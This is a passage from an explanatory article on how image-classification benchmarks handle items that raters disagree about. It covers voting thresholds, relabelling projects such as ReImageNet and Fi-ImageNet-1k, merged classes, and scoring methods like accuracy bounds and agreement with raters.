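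Crowd workers saw an image with a list of the word's meanings and selected every meaning the image showed, or none. Each image started with three workers. If fewer than 70% gave the same answer, the researchers added more workers, up to nine, and lowered the requirement to 60% once an image had eight votes. Answers had to match exactly, so a worker who selected one extra meaning counted as disagreeing. Images needed 4.2 votes on average, but 9,496 of them (9.1%) never reached the required agreement.

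The rule has some odd effects because votes come in whole numbers. Three workers have to be unanimous, but with four workers, only three have to match. If the votes arrived one at a time, an image still unsettled after four had at most two matching votes. The fifth and sixth votes could bring it to at most four out of six, or 67%, which is not enough to settle it. The seventh or eighth vote could settle it, but the ninth never could, because an image unsettled after eight votes had at most five matching votes, and six out of nine is also 67%.

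Checking after each vote also gives an image more chances to get a label, as it does when builders start with five votes and add 14. Suppose 60% of workers would give one answer and the rest would split among many others. That answer becomes the label 66% of the time under this rule, but only 48% of the time if the researchers collect nine votes and check once for 60% agreement. A fixed panel of nine would therefore probably have left more than 9.1% of the images unsettled.

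The researchers had tried to prevent disagreement by leaving out words with overlapping meanings, such as "orange", since the fruit is also that colour. Some pictures were still hard to judge. One image for "pot" could show any of four kinds of pot. Another, for "bark", shows a catlike animal emerging from a tree trunk, which might or might not remind a worker of a barking dog. More votes would not help much with the "bark" picture, because the instructions don't specify how loose an association may be.

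The workers judged that about 5% of the images had more than one meaning, which is less than the 9.1% that remained unsettled. A researcher measuring how often generators draw two meanings at once therefore needs to be careful about how to treat the unsettled images. Kaskov and colleagues say that the human answers "cannot be considered ground truth" for this task.

### The figures side by side

The table also includes the seabed photographs that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues gave to six raters. For these and for CIFAR-10H, we applied the 66% rule to votes that the researchers had collected for other purposes.

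| Benchmark | How the images were chosen | Raters per item | Possible answers | Rule | Unsettled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATS4ML | Contest entrants looked for classifier errors | Up to 33 | Yes, no, unsure | 66% of all votes | 38.5% |
| CIFAR-10H | The whole CIFAR-10 test set | 47 to 63 | One of ten classes | 66% of all votes | At most 8.4% |
| Seabed photographs | Images from one area off Denmark | 6 | Sand, stone, bad | 66% of all votes | 6.4% |
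| ImageNet, ReaL | At least one model disagreed with the old label | 5 | Yes, no or maybe for each label | Votes weighted by rater reliability | 12.7% |
| ImageNet, suspected errors | An algorithm flagged the label | 5 | Old label, suggested label, both, neither | Consensus of the workers | About 11% |
| Generated images of ambiguous words | All the images generated | 3 to 9 | Any combination of meanings, or none | 70% identical answers, or 60% from eight votes | 9.1% |

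The first three rows are the easiest to compare because they use the same threshold. The gap between CATS4ML and CIFAR-10H is at least 30 percentage points. Some of it comes from the "unsure" option, which was the most frequent answer on 19.1% of the CATS4ML pairs in the first task. But even if all of those pairs had been settled, about 19% would have remained ambiguous, more than twice the maximum for CIFAR-10H. The rest of the gap must come mainly from the pictures and the labels, but the two benchmarks differ in both, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributes.

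In the seabed figure, an image that most raters called "bad" counts as settled. Counting those images as unlabeled instead could raise the unsettled share to as much as 11.8%, higher than CIFAR-10H's.

The two ImageNet rows show similar rates, and both come from panels of five. Neither rate applies to ImageNet as a whole, because both projects showed people only images that a machine had selected. The projects also count unanimous rejections differently. An image is settled in the second project if all the workers chose "neither", but an image has no label in ReaL if all the raters rejected its proposed labels.

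The last row is hard to compare with the others because exact matching makes agreement harder to reach, repeated checks make it easier, and the net effect is unknown.

### Agreement in ten collections of images

Schmarje and colleagues assembled ten image collections with several votes per image into a benchmark called DCIC, for "data-centric image classification". The collections include medical scans and images of injuries to farm animals. They report average agreement with the most popular answer, not the share of images on which agreement fell below a threshold.

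| Collection | What raters judged | Classes | Average votes per image | Share of images in the largest class | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 51 | 10% | 95.4% |
| Plankton | Underwater plankton | 10 | 24 | 30% | 93.3% |
| Turkey | Injuries to turkeys | 3 | 15 | 76% | 91.6% |
| Treeversity#1 | Plants, one tag per person | 6 | 15 | 31% | 88.6% |
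| Mice Bone | Collagen fibres in mice | 3 | 15 | 70% | 85.1% |
| Benthic | Seafloor plants and animals | 10 | 5 | 40% | 82.6% |
| Synthetic | Coloured circles and ellipses | 6 | 99 | 18% | 74.4% |
| Quality MRI | Quality of medical scans | 2 | 100 | 64% | 71.6% |
| Treeversity#6 | Plants, several tags per person | 6 | 35 | 31% | 66.5% |
| Pig | Severity of tail injuries | 4 | 7 | 41% | 65.3% |

Average agreement doesn't determine how many images are ambiguous, but the pig images and CIFAR-10H are far enough apart to rank. At least 13% of the pig images must fall below the 66% threshold, given their average, their spread of 19.5 points and the fact that the top answer among four always gets at least a quarter of the votes. The maximum for CIFAR-10H is 8.4%. The real figure for the pigs is probably much higher than 13%, since even their average is below the threshold. The same kind of calculation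 gives a maximum of 20% for plankton and 23% for turkeys.

The order in the middle of the table is less meaningful, because agreement looks higher with fewer votes. When people are evenly split between two answers, the leading one gets an average of 69% of the votes in a panel of five, but only 54% in a panel of 100. The 82.6% for the seafloor images, which got about five votes each, is therefore inflated more than the 74.4% for the coloured shapes. Agreement also looks higher when one class dominates, as it does among the turkey images. The medical scans had only two possible answers, so agreement on them could not have been below 50%.

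Volunteers labeled the plankton, and hired workers with what Schmarje and colleagues call "high domain knowledge" judged the pigs, but the volunteers agreed with each other far more often. Kinds of plankton may be hard to learn, but injuries vary continuously in severity, so two people who see the same wound may draw the line between grades in different places. Training can make their grading more consistent, but some wounds will still be borderline.

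The two Treeversity collections show how much the format of the answers matters. Both come from the same crowdsourcing project at Harvard's Arnold Arboretum and use the same six classes. The first includes only answers in which a person gave an image exactly one of the six tags. The second includes all answers, and its average agreement is 66.5%, compared with 88.6% for the first. Much of that difference may come from counting each tag as a separate vote rather than from disagreement. If everyone gives an image the same two tags, each tag gets only half of the votes, so a builder who required 66% agreement would call the image ambiguous even though its raters were unanimous.

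### What makes the share larger or smaller

The unsettled share probably depends most on how builders select the images. The expert review for *Pervasive Label Errors* is a rare direct measure of the effect of selection, because it included 1,000 images that the paper's algorithm had not flagged. The experts found a problem with 16.0% of these labels, compared with 41.3% of the 934 flagged ones. Excluding images whose only problem was having more than one correct label, the figures are 6.9% and 28.3%. These rates measure wrong labels rather than disagreement, but a selection method that picks out wrong labels will probably also pick out pictures that people find hard to judge.

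The people who build a benchmark can set its ambiguity directly. For the coloured shapes in DCIC, Schmarje and colleagues deliberately made some that were partway between two colours or between a circle and an ellipse. Raters agreed with the most popular answer only 74.4% of the time, and a different mix of shapes could have produced almost any other figure. Builders also influence the ambiguity of photograph benchmarks, though less visibly, through the images they select. Filtering images by vote removes disputed ones before anyone counts them, while searching for difficult cases increases their share.

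Fine distinctions between classes also leave more items unsettled. Shankar and colleagues tested five trained people, all co-authors, on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. Their average error rate was 4.9% over all classes but 1.6% on the 590 classes of objects. All five gave a wrong answer on ten of the 2,000 images in the full test, which also drew on ImageNet-V2. Nine of these images showed dogs and one showed a monkey. The researchers had studied breed guides and consulted a dog show judge, but a photograph of a mixed-breed dog may not show enough to determine the label. When Beyer and colleagues asked raters to review the models' remaining mistakes, the raters called some of them "undecidable", often because they could not tell the classes apart.

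Some benchmark builders avoid this difficulty by dropping the hardest classes. The annotators for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* skipped most of the fine-grained wildlife classes because earlier work had found them extremely hard to label. A low unsettled share among the remaining classes is therefore weak evidence about the full set of 1,000.

The effect of image quality depends on what raters have to distinguish. CIFAR-10's images are poor but good enough to tell a horse from an aeroplane. The seabed photographs had only two real classes, but raters had to cope with cloudy water and estimate how much of the ground was stone. Sharper pictures would help with the cloudy water but do little to make the stone easier to estimate.

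Changing the agreement threshold can change the ambiguous share severalfold, even with the same images and votes. In the seabed study, requiring all six raters to agree instead of four would raise that share from 6.4% to 26.1%.

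## Settling items that more votes do not settle

When a larger panel still leaves an item below the threshold, the benchmark's builders can look for more information about the picture, rewrite the class definition, accept several labels, send the item to reviewers, let raters discuss it, merge classes or consult a model. Which of these helps depends on why the item is ambiguous.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tried matching the remedy to the cause on two text tasks, rating how similar two words are and how toxic a comment is. Raters marked a range of acceptable ratings on a scale instead of a single point. Wide ranges meant that individual raters were unsure, and ranges that overlapped less than chance would predict meant that raters disagreed. When raters were unsure, the remedy was to add context, such as a sentence using each word. When they disagreed, small groups discussed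 why their ratings differed and then wrote a new guideline.

Each task had 50 items. On the five items where raters were least sure, context narrowed the ranges by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. On the five with the most disagreement, guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2%, respectively. Some of each drop may be chance, because so few items were used and they were picked for their extreme scores. Adding context to every item raised disagreement by 2.1% and 3.5%, which is evidence against using a remedy everywhere.

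In an image benchmark with an "unsure" option, the share of unsure votes and the split between yes and no votes can approximate the two measures.

### Information from outside the picture

When a picture doesn't show enough to settle its label, benchmark builders can sometimes find the evidence elsewhere. One ImageNet photograph is labeled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that most people could not tell from a sidewinder. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used a reverse image search to trace the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and this confirmed that the snake was a sidewinder.

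A label found this way is more likely to be right, but it rests on evidence that the model isn't given. Testing a model on such a label may be fair for the snakes, since a specialist might tell them apart by sight. It would be less fair for the possible Thanksgiving dinner in CATS4ML, because a model given only an image of the table would have to guess, even if the benchmark's builders knew the date.

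Experts help when the picture is good enough but ordinary raters don't know the classes. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick worked with ecologists to review the 13,450 ImageNet validation images of wild animals. They found that 12% of the labels were wrong and that many of the classes were ill-defined or overlapping. Even an expert can't settle a label when the class has no clear boundary. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* describes an expert review of four classes from the weasel family that ran into the same problem. Almost all the pictures labeled "black-footed ferret", an endangered wild species, showed domestic ferrets. Polecats were harder still, because they are the ancestors of domestic ferrets and can interbreed with them. People often tell the two apart by the surroundings rather than the animal.

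### New definitions and several labels per image

Volkov and colleagues went further and relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, rewriting classes as they went, and named the result ReImageNet. The seven raters included dog enthusiasts and car buffs, but none was an expert in the subjects of the classes.

The researchers divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, with a median of seven per group, so that a rater had to keep only a few in mind. Before labelling, the rater looked through the pictures in each class, consulted reference works and wrote a definition in a shared table. Because raters started from the pictures, while ImageNet's original workers had started from the class name, they found classes whose names were wrong. For example, "ear, spike, capitulum" officially means the head of a grain plant, but most of its pictures show corn on the cob and the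 like. In clear cases like this, the team preferred to rename the class rather than discard the pictures.

Raters then drew a box around each object and could give one box several labels, such as "cardigan" and "wool". To help them notice objects, the software showed boxes from an object detector and 20 classes suggested by another model, both of which raters could ignore.

Some questions about class boundaries were resolved by adding a tag instead of forcing a yes or no. When raters asked whether a toy gun counts as a gun, the researchers introduced a tag for toys, drawings and other imitations, so that raters could label the toy a gun and also mark it as an imitation. They added a similar tag for reflections in mirrors and water. The same method would suit the bird drawings that divided the CATS4ML raters, because users of the benchmark could later include or exclude drawings without a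 new vote.

| New labels | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One label, the same as ImageNet's | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One label, different from ImageNet's | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several labels, including ImageNet's | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several labels, not including ImageNet's | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No valid class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

Volkov and colleagues put the share of incorrect ImageNet labels at about 12%, which matches the combined share of the second, fourth and fifth rows. The third row is much larger, with 15,279 images whose old label was correct but incomplete. A rule that accepts only one label could have made raters seem to disagree on these images.

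The share of images with several labels depends on what raters have to look for. Earlier relabelling projects found that between 11% and 22% were such images, compared with 33.3% here. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to their original instruction, which was to label every visible object. They dropped it after finding that the labels depended on how hard each person searched for objects a few dozen pixels wide. The final rule is to label objects that stand out at first sight. This saves work, but people can still differ about what stands out, which the researchers list among the remaining sources of inconsistency.

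Clearer definitions did not remove all doubt. In two pictures of white cream on skin, a beach in the background of one suggests sunscreen and a festival in the other suggests body paint, but either label could fit both. The software had a "Not sure" button for such cases. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raters left 2,123 images (4.2%) marked as uncertain and only 474 marked as having no ImageNet class. The 1,886 images in the last row of the table therefore probably include many that the raters were unsure about. The labels are also still changing. *ReImageNet*, an earlier description of the dataset, puts the share without a valid label at 4.7% rather than 3.8%, and a second round of checking is under way.

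### A small trained team instead of a crowd

Volkov and colleagues had expected existing studies of ImageNet's faults to let them write reliable instructions in advance. But raters kept finding cases the instructions did not cover, so the researchers revised definitions throughout the project. They prefer a small team mainly because seven people in a group chat can agree on a new rule the same day, whereas someone who runs a crowdsourced task has to finish the guidelines before the work starts and can't easily change them afterwards. They also note that a majority vote cannot remove mistakes that most of a crowd shares, and they cite a finding that on fine-grained classes one expert's label was better than the average of ten from a crowd.

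These arguments are strongest for unclear classes, where most of the work is deciding what the class should mean, and weaker where the question is how people in general see a picture. All seven raters have a European background, and the researchers acknowledge that this may affect how they interpret some concepts, such as the abaya, a robe they had to study online. They also acknowledge that an error in the shared table spreads to every image of the class, that the raters were not wildlife experts, and that the models' suggestions may have influenced the raters.

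ReImageNet is also less useful for measuring ambiguity. Several raters labelled the same images only in periodic checks, so it gives a decision for each image but no vote shares.

### Reviewing disputes in stages

The 2,597 images that the ReImageNet raters could not label became the starting point for Fi-ImageNet-1k, a collection for testing whether models can recognise that an object belongs to none of the classes they know. Rozumnyi and colleagues needed to determine which of these images showed something outside ImageNet's classes.

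Two trained raters examined every image independently. They had a model's description of the image, the results of a reverse image search, the original label and two lists of similar ImageNet classes. Each rater decided that the image showed an ImageNet class, that it showed something else they could name, or that it was ambiguous. If the two agreed, their decision was final. If not, they reviewed the image together with a third rater. If the three could not all agree, they marked the image ambiguous.

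| First raters' mark | Images | Outside ImageNet, with a name | In an ImageNet class | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 (43.2%) | 197 (41.6%) | 72 (15.2%) |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 (21.2%) | 765 (36.0%) | 908 (42.8%) |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 (25.2%) | 962 (37.0%) | 980 (37.7%) |

The review settled 62% of the images. It also overturned many decisions that had not looked doubtful. Of the 474 images that a trained rater had marked as showing no ImageNet class, 197 did show one. A rater can easily overlook the right class among 1,000, and a second person with a list of likely candidates can correct that. The review was less successful with images marked uncertain, more of which probably lacked enough evidence to decide.

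The 980 ambiguous images make up about 2% of ImageNet's validation set, and Rozumnyi and colleagues excluded them from their experiments. That 2% isn't comparable with the 38.5% in CATS4ML, because nobody reviewed the images that a ReImageNet rater had labelled confidently but another person might have disputed. The 980 include both images that two raters independently called ambiguous and images on which three raters failed to agree. The standard was also stricter than a classification benchmark needs, because an image can clearly show none of the 1,000 classes even when nobody can name what it does show.

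Reviewing in stages reduces the number of judgments needed. Two judgments on each of 2,597 images come to 5,194, plus the joint reviews, while two on every validation image would have come to 100,000. The reduction depends on the first raters' willingness to admit doubt, because reviewers never see the images that those raters mislabel with confidence.

### Agreement through discussion

Discussion, such as the joint review in Fi-ImageNet-1k, can help when one rater has noticed a detail that the others missed or when raters have been using different definitions. The clearest evidence comes from text tasks with known answers. *Cicero* (2019) describes a system in which crowd workers argued in real time about whether a text expressed a given relation. Their average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points in earlier systems that allowed less back-and-forth.

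Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied when discussion can settle a disputed case. They used a task with objective answers and a partly subjective one, detecting sarcasm. Workers first classified texts alone. The researchers then put them into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of written discussion, each worker chose again in private and could answer "irresolvable" instead of picking a class. Whether a group settled a case depended on why and how strongly its members had disagreed, on how much and how well they discussed it, and on the task.

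Several details of this procedure protect against agreement for its own sake. Workers did not see each other's revised answers until everyone had finished. Those with few disputed cases got other texts to classify, so nobody could shorten the job by initially guessing the majority answer. Workers could also answer "irresolvable" instead of giving in. The procedure takes time because workers had to return for four stages at hourly intervals. Schaekermann and colleagues put off testing images because raters would need a way to highlight parts of a picture while they talked.

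Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence of correctness than agreement before it. Suppose three raters each have a 70% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly. If they answer independently, all three are right 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time, so a unanimous answer is correct in 93% of cases. If two of them adopt the view of whoever speaks first, they are always unanimous but still right only 70% of the time. Real discussions fall somewhere in between or do better, since people also exchange reasons. The raters' confidence is no guide to correctness either. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research on juries in which members who had to reach a unanimous verdict reported more confidence in it.

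A procedure that has to end in a decision can't show that its items had clear answers. The experts who audited ImageNet labels for *Pervasive Label Errors* resolved every initial disagreement through discussion, but this may mean either that every image had a clear answer or that somebody always gave way. A better test is to have separate groups discuss the same items. If they reach the same conclusion, their reasons are probably based on something in the picture. If each group is unanimous but the groups differ, the item is still ambiguous.

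### Coarser classes

Discussion helps little when raters understand the classes and the picture but draw the line between two grades in different places. The builders can then merge the two grades. Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, studied webcam pictures taken around Mount Fuji. Their 22 raters classed the view of the mountain as perfect, clear, cloudy or obscured, with a separate answer for unusable pictures. The researchers compared 2,168 of these votes with one author's labels.

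The votes matched the author's exact class only 49.1% of the time. After the researchers merged "perfect" with "clear" and "cloudy" with "obscured", 90.2% matched, with a range of 89% to 93% across sessions. Merging classes always raises agreement somewhat, because having fewer options makes lucky matches more likely. If the classes were equally common, luck alone would produce 25% agreement with four classes and 50% with two. Agreement was about a third of the way from luck to perfect with the exact classes and about four fifths of the way with the merged ones, so most of the improvement is real.

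The effect is so large because merging "cloudy" with "obscured" removes the boundary that caused the most trouble. When the author had chosen "cloudy", raters chose "obscured" 59% of the time and "cloudy" only 21%. Merging "clear" with "cloudy" would have left that disagreement in place. Benchmark builders should therefore check which classes raters confuse before deciding which to merge.

The author's own labels were unstable too. When the author relabelled 232 pictures three months later, 54% of the labels changed. Some of these changes may have little to do with cloud, because only 161 of the pictures got one of the four visibility classes both times. Of those 161, 89% stayed on the same side of the good/poor division. Nobody can expect a panel to match a reference more closely than the person who made it does, and Bible and colleagues conclude that the exact classes are not a clean ground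 truth.

If the votes already exist, merging classes requires no more labelling. Suppose four of ten raters answer "perfect", four answer "clear" and two answer "cloudy". No class reaches 66%, but merging "perfect" and "clear" into "good" gives 80%. The benchmark's builders can then no longer test the finer distinction. That doesn't matter to a traveller who only wants to know whether Mount Fuji is visible, but a benchmark of dog breeds that accepts "terrier" no longer tests breeds. Pictures near the remaining boundary also stay as doubtful as before. Bible and colleagues suggest that future raters could give a number from 0 to 100, and researchers could derive classes from those numbers later.

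### Models as raters

A model can identify an object that a person overlooked or a species that the person doesn't know. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, the group that later made ReImageNet tested how often people accept such help. They had already relabelled 31,250 images from 625 classes. Raters then rechecked the 2,972 images whose new labels did not include ImageNet's original one. They saw the new labels, the original label and the answers of two models, GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, in random order and without their sources.

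GPT-4o had given a valid answer that differed from the new labels on about half of the 2,972 images. The raters' decisions on that half can be calculated from the paper's totals.

| Decision | Images with one new label | Images with several |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the new label with GPT-4o's | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Combined the two | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| Kept new labels without adding GPT-4o's | 30.9% | 47.5% |
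| Rejected both | 16.5% | 3.0% |

People accepted or merged GPT-4o's answer in about half of the cases (52.6% and 49.5%). On images with several labels, this nearly always meant adding an object rather than correcting a mistake. On images with one label, the trained raters' first answer was entirely wrong half of the time, but these images were unusually difficult, so that isn't the raters' general error rate. About 550 labels were entirely wrong, or 1.8% of the 31,250 images. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

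The objection is that models then influence the labels used to score them. After raters saw GPT-4o's answers, its measured accuracy on the 2,972 images rose from 34% to 55%. If no other labels changed, that would add about two percentage points to its accuracy over the whole collection. Some of the gain is deserved because the model was right and the original label was wrong. But some may come from unsure raters accepting a plausible suggestion, and the study can't separate the two. Volkov and colleagues themselves warn that a benchmark labelled by the models it evaluates may measure "consistency with the annotator-model's training distribution" instead of ability.

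They reply that people make every decision in ReImageNet, and that the suggestions are optional and anonymous. They consider trained raters with a model's help better than either alone. Labels made without such help aren't neutral either, since models trained on ImageNet have learned its mistakes and get credit for repeating them. This is a good argument for using models to find errors, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Anonymity keeps raters from trusting a suggestion because a famous model made it, but they can still trust it without knowing its source.

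Using a model to choose which images to review can also bias a benchmark, even if raters judge perfectly. Suppose 100 images have wrong labels. Models A and B each recognise 60 of them, independently of each other, and repeat the wrong label on the other 40. The builders review only the images on which A disagrees with the label, and correct all 60. Model A now matches all 100 labels, including the 40 that are still wrong. Model B matches 36 of the corrected labels and 16 of the wrong ones, so it scores 52%, even though it recognises as many of the images as A does.

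The GPT-4o study avoided this by rechecking all 2,972 images, whether or not the model disagreed with the label. Builders who can't recheck every image could recheck those where models from several developers disagree with the label, plus a random sample of the rest. They could measure how far suggestions sway raters by planting some wrong ones and counting how many the raters accept. They could also exclude any model that supplied suggestions from the comparison, though related models may share its mistakes.

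## Reporting accuracy when some items have no label

Review, discussion and merged classes still leave some items without a label. A model will answer those items anyway, so anyone reporting its accuracy has to decide how to treat the answers. They can leave the items out, calculate the highest and lowest accuracy the model could have, or compare its answers with the raters' votes.

In CATS4ML, 6,564 of the 10,668 pairs were settled (61.5%) and 4,104 were ambiguous (38.5%). Suppose a model gives the raters' answer on 80% of the settled pairs, or about 5,251 of them. Its accuracy on the whole benchmark depends on the method used to score the ambiguous pairs.

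### Leaving the ambiguous items out

The simplest figure is

accuracy on settled items = (settled items the model gets right) ÷ (all settled items)

which is 80% here. It requires no assumption about the ambiguous pairs, provided nobody reads it as a score for the whole benchmark. To read it that way, one would have to assume that the model does equally well on pictures that divided the raters. That is unlikely, since Recht and colleagues found that models do better on images that people agree about.

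For the same reason, a stricter voting threshold will probably raise the measured accuracy even though the model hasn't changed. Readers can allow for this if they see the share of settled pairs next to the accuracy, as in "80% on the 61.5% of pairs that were settled".

### The best and worst cases

Another approach is to count every ambiguous item as wrong and then every one as right. If s is the settled share and a is the accuracy on settled items,

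lower bound = s × a

upper bound = s × a + (1 − s)

The hypothetical model's accuracy on all 10,668 pairs is then between 49.2% and 87.7%. The six real classifiers in the study matched the raters' label on an average of 64.8% of settled pairs, so their average accuracy on all pairs is between 39.9% and 78.3%.

The bounds assume that every item has one correct answer, known or not, and that the settled labels are right. Their weakness is that they can be far apart. The gap always equals the share of ambiguous items, which is 38.5 percentage points for any model tested on CATS4ML but at most 8.4 points on CIFAR-10H. The extremes are also implausible, because a model is unlikely to get all 4,104 ambiguous pairs in CATS4ML wrong. If the model gets at least half of those pairs right, the lower bound rises to 68.5%. But it may not, because the contest's entrants chose pictures to fool classifiers.

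### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model is right on 77% of the settled pairs. Its accuracy bounds are 47.4% and 85.8%, which overlap almost entirely with the first model's. It may still be possible to tell which model is better, because where both give the same answer to an ambiguous pair, they are either both right or both wrong, and the difference between their accuracies doesn't change.

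Only the ambiguous items on which the models answer differently can matter. If there are d of these among N items, and the models get c₁ and c₂ settled items right, the first model's lead is between

(c₁ − c₂ − d) ÷ N and (c₁ − c₂ + d) ÷ N

The first model leads by 197 pairs among the settled ones. If the two models give different answers on 150 ambiguous pairs, its overall lead is between 47 and 347 pairs, or 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, so it is ahead whatever the true answers are. If they differ on 300, its lead is between −1.0 and 4.7 points, so either model could be ahead.

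In this example, the order is certain only if the models differ on fewer than 197 ambiguous pairs, or 4.8% of them. Similar models may meet that condition, but very different ones probably won't. On 62% of the settled CATS4ML pairs, some of the six classifiers were right and others were wrong. Anyone who has the models' answers can count the ambiguous pairs on which they differ without collecting another vote, so this is one of the easiest figures to report.

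### Whether there is a true answer to find

"Accuracy on all items" still has a clear meaning when an answer exists but nobody on the panel knows it. For example, a dinner either took place on Thanksgiving or did not, and the bounds contain the accuracy the builders would measure if they learned the date.

A drawing of a bird is different, because more information about the drawing wouldn't settle whether it counts as a "bird", so the builders have to make a rule. The accuracy under any rule falls within the bounds, but many scores within the bounds correspond to no sensible rule. Suppose 1,000 of the ambiguous pairs are bird drawings and the model answers yes to 700. It gets 700 right if drawings count as birds and 300 right if they don't. The bounds allow anything from 0 to 1,000 because they allow a separate decision for each drawing. If the builders accept both answers, every model is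 right on these pairs, so the pairs cannot help to compare models.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes a similar case in medicine. To diagnose a blood cancer, doctors count plasma cells in bone marrow, which vary continuously from normal to highly abnormal. Gitau argues that when two specialists disagree about a borderline cell, neither is simply wrong, because they apply slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. A model's 94% accuracy then means that it agrees with one particular consensus 94% of the time, which is a weaker claim than being right about 94% of the cells.

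The 94% still has some use, but for items without a true answer, readers need to know whose answers or which rule a single accuracy figure refers to. One way to make this clear is to measure how often the model agrees with people instead of how often it gives a correct label.

### Scoring against the votes

Votes can enter the score in two ways. The more cautious one keeps the most common answer as the label but gives disputed items less weight:

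weighted accuracy = Σ wᵢcᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the largest vote share on item i, and cᵢ is 1 if the model gives the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. The weighting assumes that the most common answer is more likely to be right the more people give it. The adjustment is mild. An evenly split yes/no item still weighs half as much as a unanimous one, and a model still gets no credit for the answer that isn't counted as the most common, even though half of the raters chose it. If "unsure" is the most common answer, as it was on 2,039 pairs in the first CATS4ML task, a model that can only output yes or no is marked wrong whichever it gives.

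The other way gives the model credit for whatever share of raters agree with it. If pᵢ(k) is the share of votes for answer k on item i, and mᵢ is the model's answer,

agreement with a random rater = (1 ÷ N) × Σ pᵢ(mᵢ)

This score is the chance that a random rater gives the same answer as the model on a random item. On the invented bird photograph with 11 yes, five no and three unsure votes, a model scores 0.58 for answering "yes" and 0.26 for answering "no". Nobody has to set a threshold or decide which items are ambiguous.

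To calculate both scores for the hypothetical model, suppose that raters split 90% to 10% between yes and no on each settled CATS4ML pair. Suppose also that 50% of raters choose one answer on each ambiguous pair, 25% choose the other and 25% are unsure, and that the model picks the more popular answer on half of these pairs.

| What the report gives | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on settled pairs | 80.0%, with 61.5% of pairs settled |
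| Lower and upper bounds | 49.2% to 87.7% |
| Weighted accuracy | 72.3% |
| Agreement with a random rater | 60.0% |

All four rows describe the same answers by the same model. A reader who sees only "80%" could form quite a different opinion of the model from one who sees only "60%".

Agreement with a random rater also has weaknesses as a score. A vote for one answer counts as a rejection of the other, so a model loses credit even on the items that Guerdan and colleagues describe, where raters would have accepted both. A model also gains credit for repeating a popular mistake, and the score measures agreement only with the kind of people who were in the pool.

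### The ceiling, and the average rater

A model that gives one answer per item cannot agree with everyone when raters are split. The most it can earn on an item is the largest vote share, and it earns that by giving the most popular answer. Averaging over the items gives a ceiling:

ceiling = (1 ÷ N) × Σ maxₖ pᵢ(k)

In the worked example, the best possible score is 74.6%, so the model's 60.0% is closer to the ceiling than it looks. The average agreement figures that Schmarje and colleagues calculated for ten image collections are also ceilings, such as 95.4% for CIFAR-10H and 65.3% for the pig injuries. A model that scores 65% on the pig images is close to perfect by this measure. For CATS4ML, the published counts show only that the real ceiling lies between 53% and 87%. With few votes per item, the calculated ceiling is too high, because chance inflates the leading answer's share.

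People don't reach the ceiling either. The chance that two raters agree on an item is the sum of the squared vote shares, Σₖ pᵢ(k)². This is at most the largest share, because the shares add up to 1 and replacing one factor in each square with the largest share cannot lower the sum. On an item that splits 60 to 40, two people agree 52% of the time, while a model that gives the majority answer agrees with 60% of people. In the worked example, the average rater's agreement is 64.9%.

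When accuracy is measured as agreement with raters, a model can beat the average rater by predicting the most popular answer. A higher score shows that the model predicts other people's answers better than a typical rater does. That may be a real achievement on hard pictures, and it may also reflect raters' misclicks, which models don't make. It does not show that the model identifies the pictures more accurately than people do. Suppose 60% of raters mistake a sidewinder for a horned viper and 40% recognise it. A model that repeats the mistake scores 60%, the average rater 52%, and a snake expert 40%.

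The comparison also has to leave out each rater's own vote, or raters get credit for agreeing with themselves. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) describes this leave-one-out design, which requires all three dermatologists to review every case.

The ceiling applies to agreement with individual raters. Against the majority label, a model can in principle score 100%, even on items where raters split three to two. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, calculate that a new expert should match the majority label on 60% of such items, because the new expert resembles those who voted. They extend this figure to any classifier, but a model need not behave like a randomly chosen expert. They also cite earlier work in which models scored 67% on a task where people scored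 57%.

### An early correction, for toxic comments

Medical researchers had raised the problem by 2020, when Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues pointed out in *Discrepancy Ratio* that earlier work had concentrated on noisy labels in training, not in evaluation. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed a correction in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that became well known. It was meant to score a classifier against individual people without penalising it for their slips.

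Their method starts from each rater's primary label, which is the answer that person would give most often if asked about the same item many times. If a rater departs from it with probability p, two answers by the same rater to a yes/no question will differ with probability

r = 2p − 2p²

Researchers can measure r by repeating some questions and then solve for p. In one group of disputed comments from a large collection rated for toxicity, r was 0.291, which makes p about 0.18. They then remove that much noise from the vote shares. A comment that 60% of raters called toxic moves to about 65%, because slips pull the votes towards an even split. They draw ten primary labels per comment from the corrected shares and score the classifier against each of them.

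For one toxicity model, the results before and after were:

| Measure | Against the majority label | Against individual primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Precision | 0.527 | 0.514 |
| Recall | 0.827 | 0.499 |

AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that the model flags.

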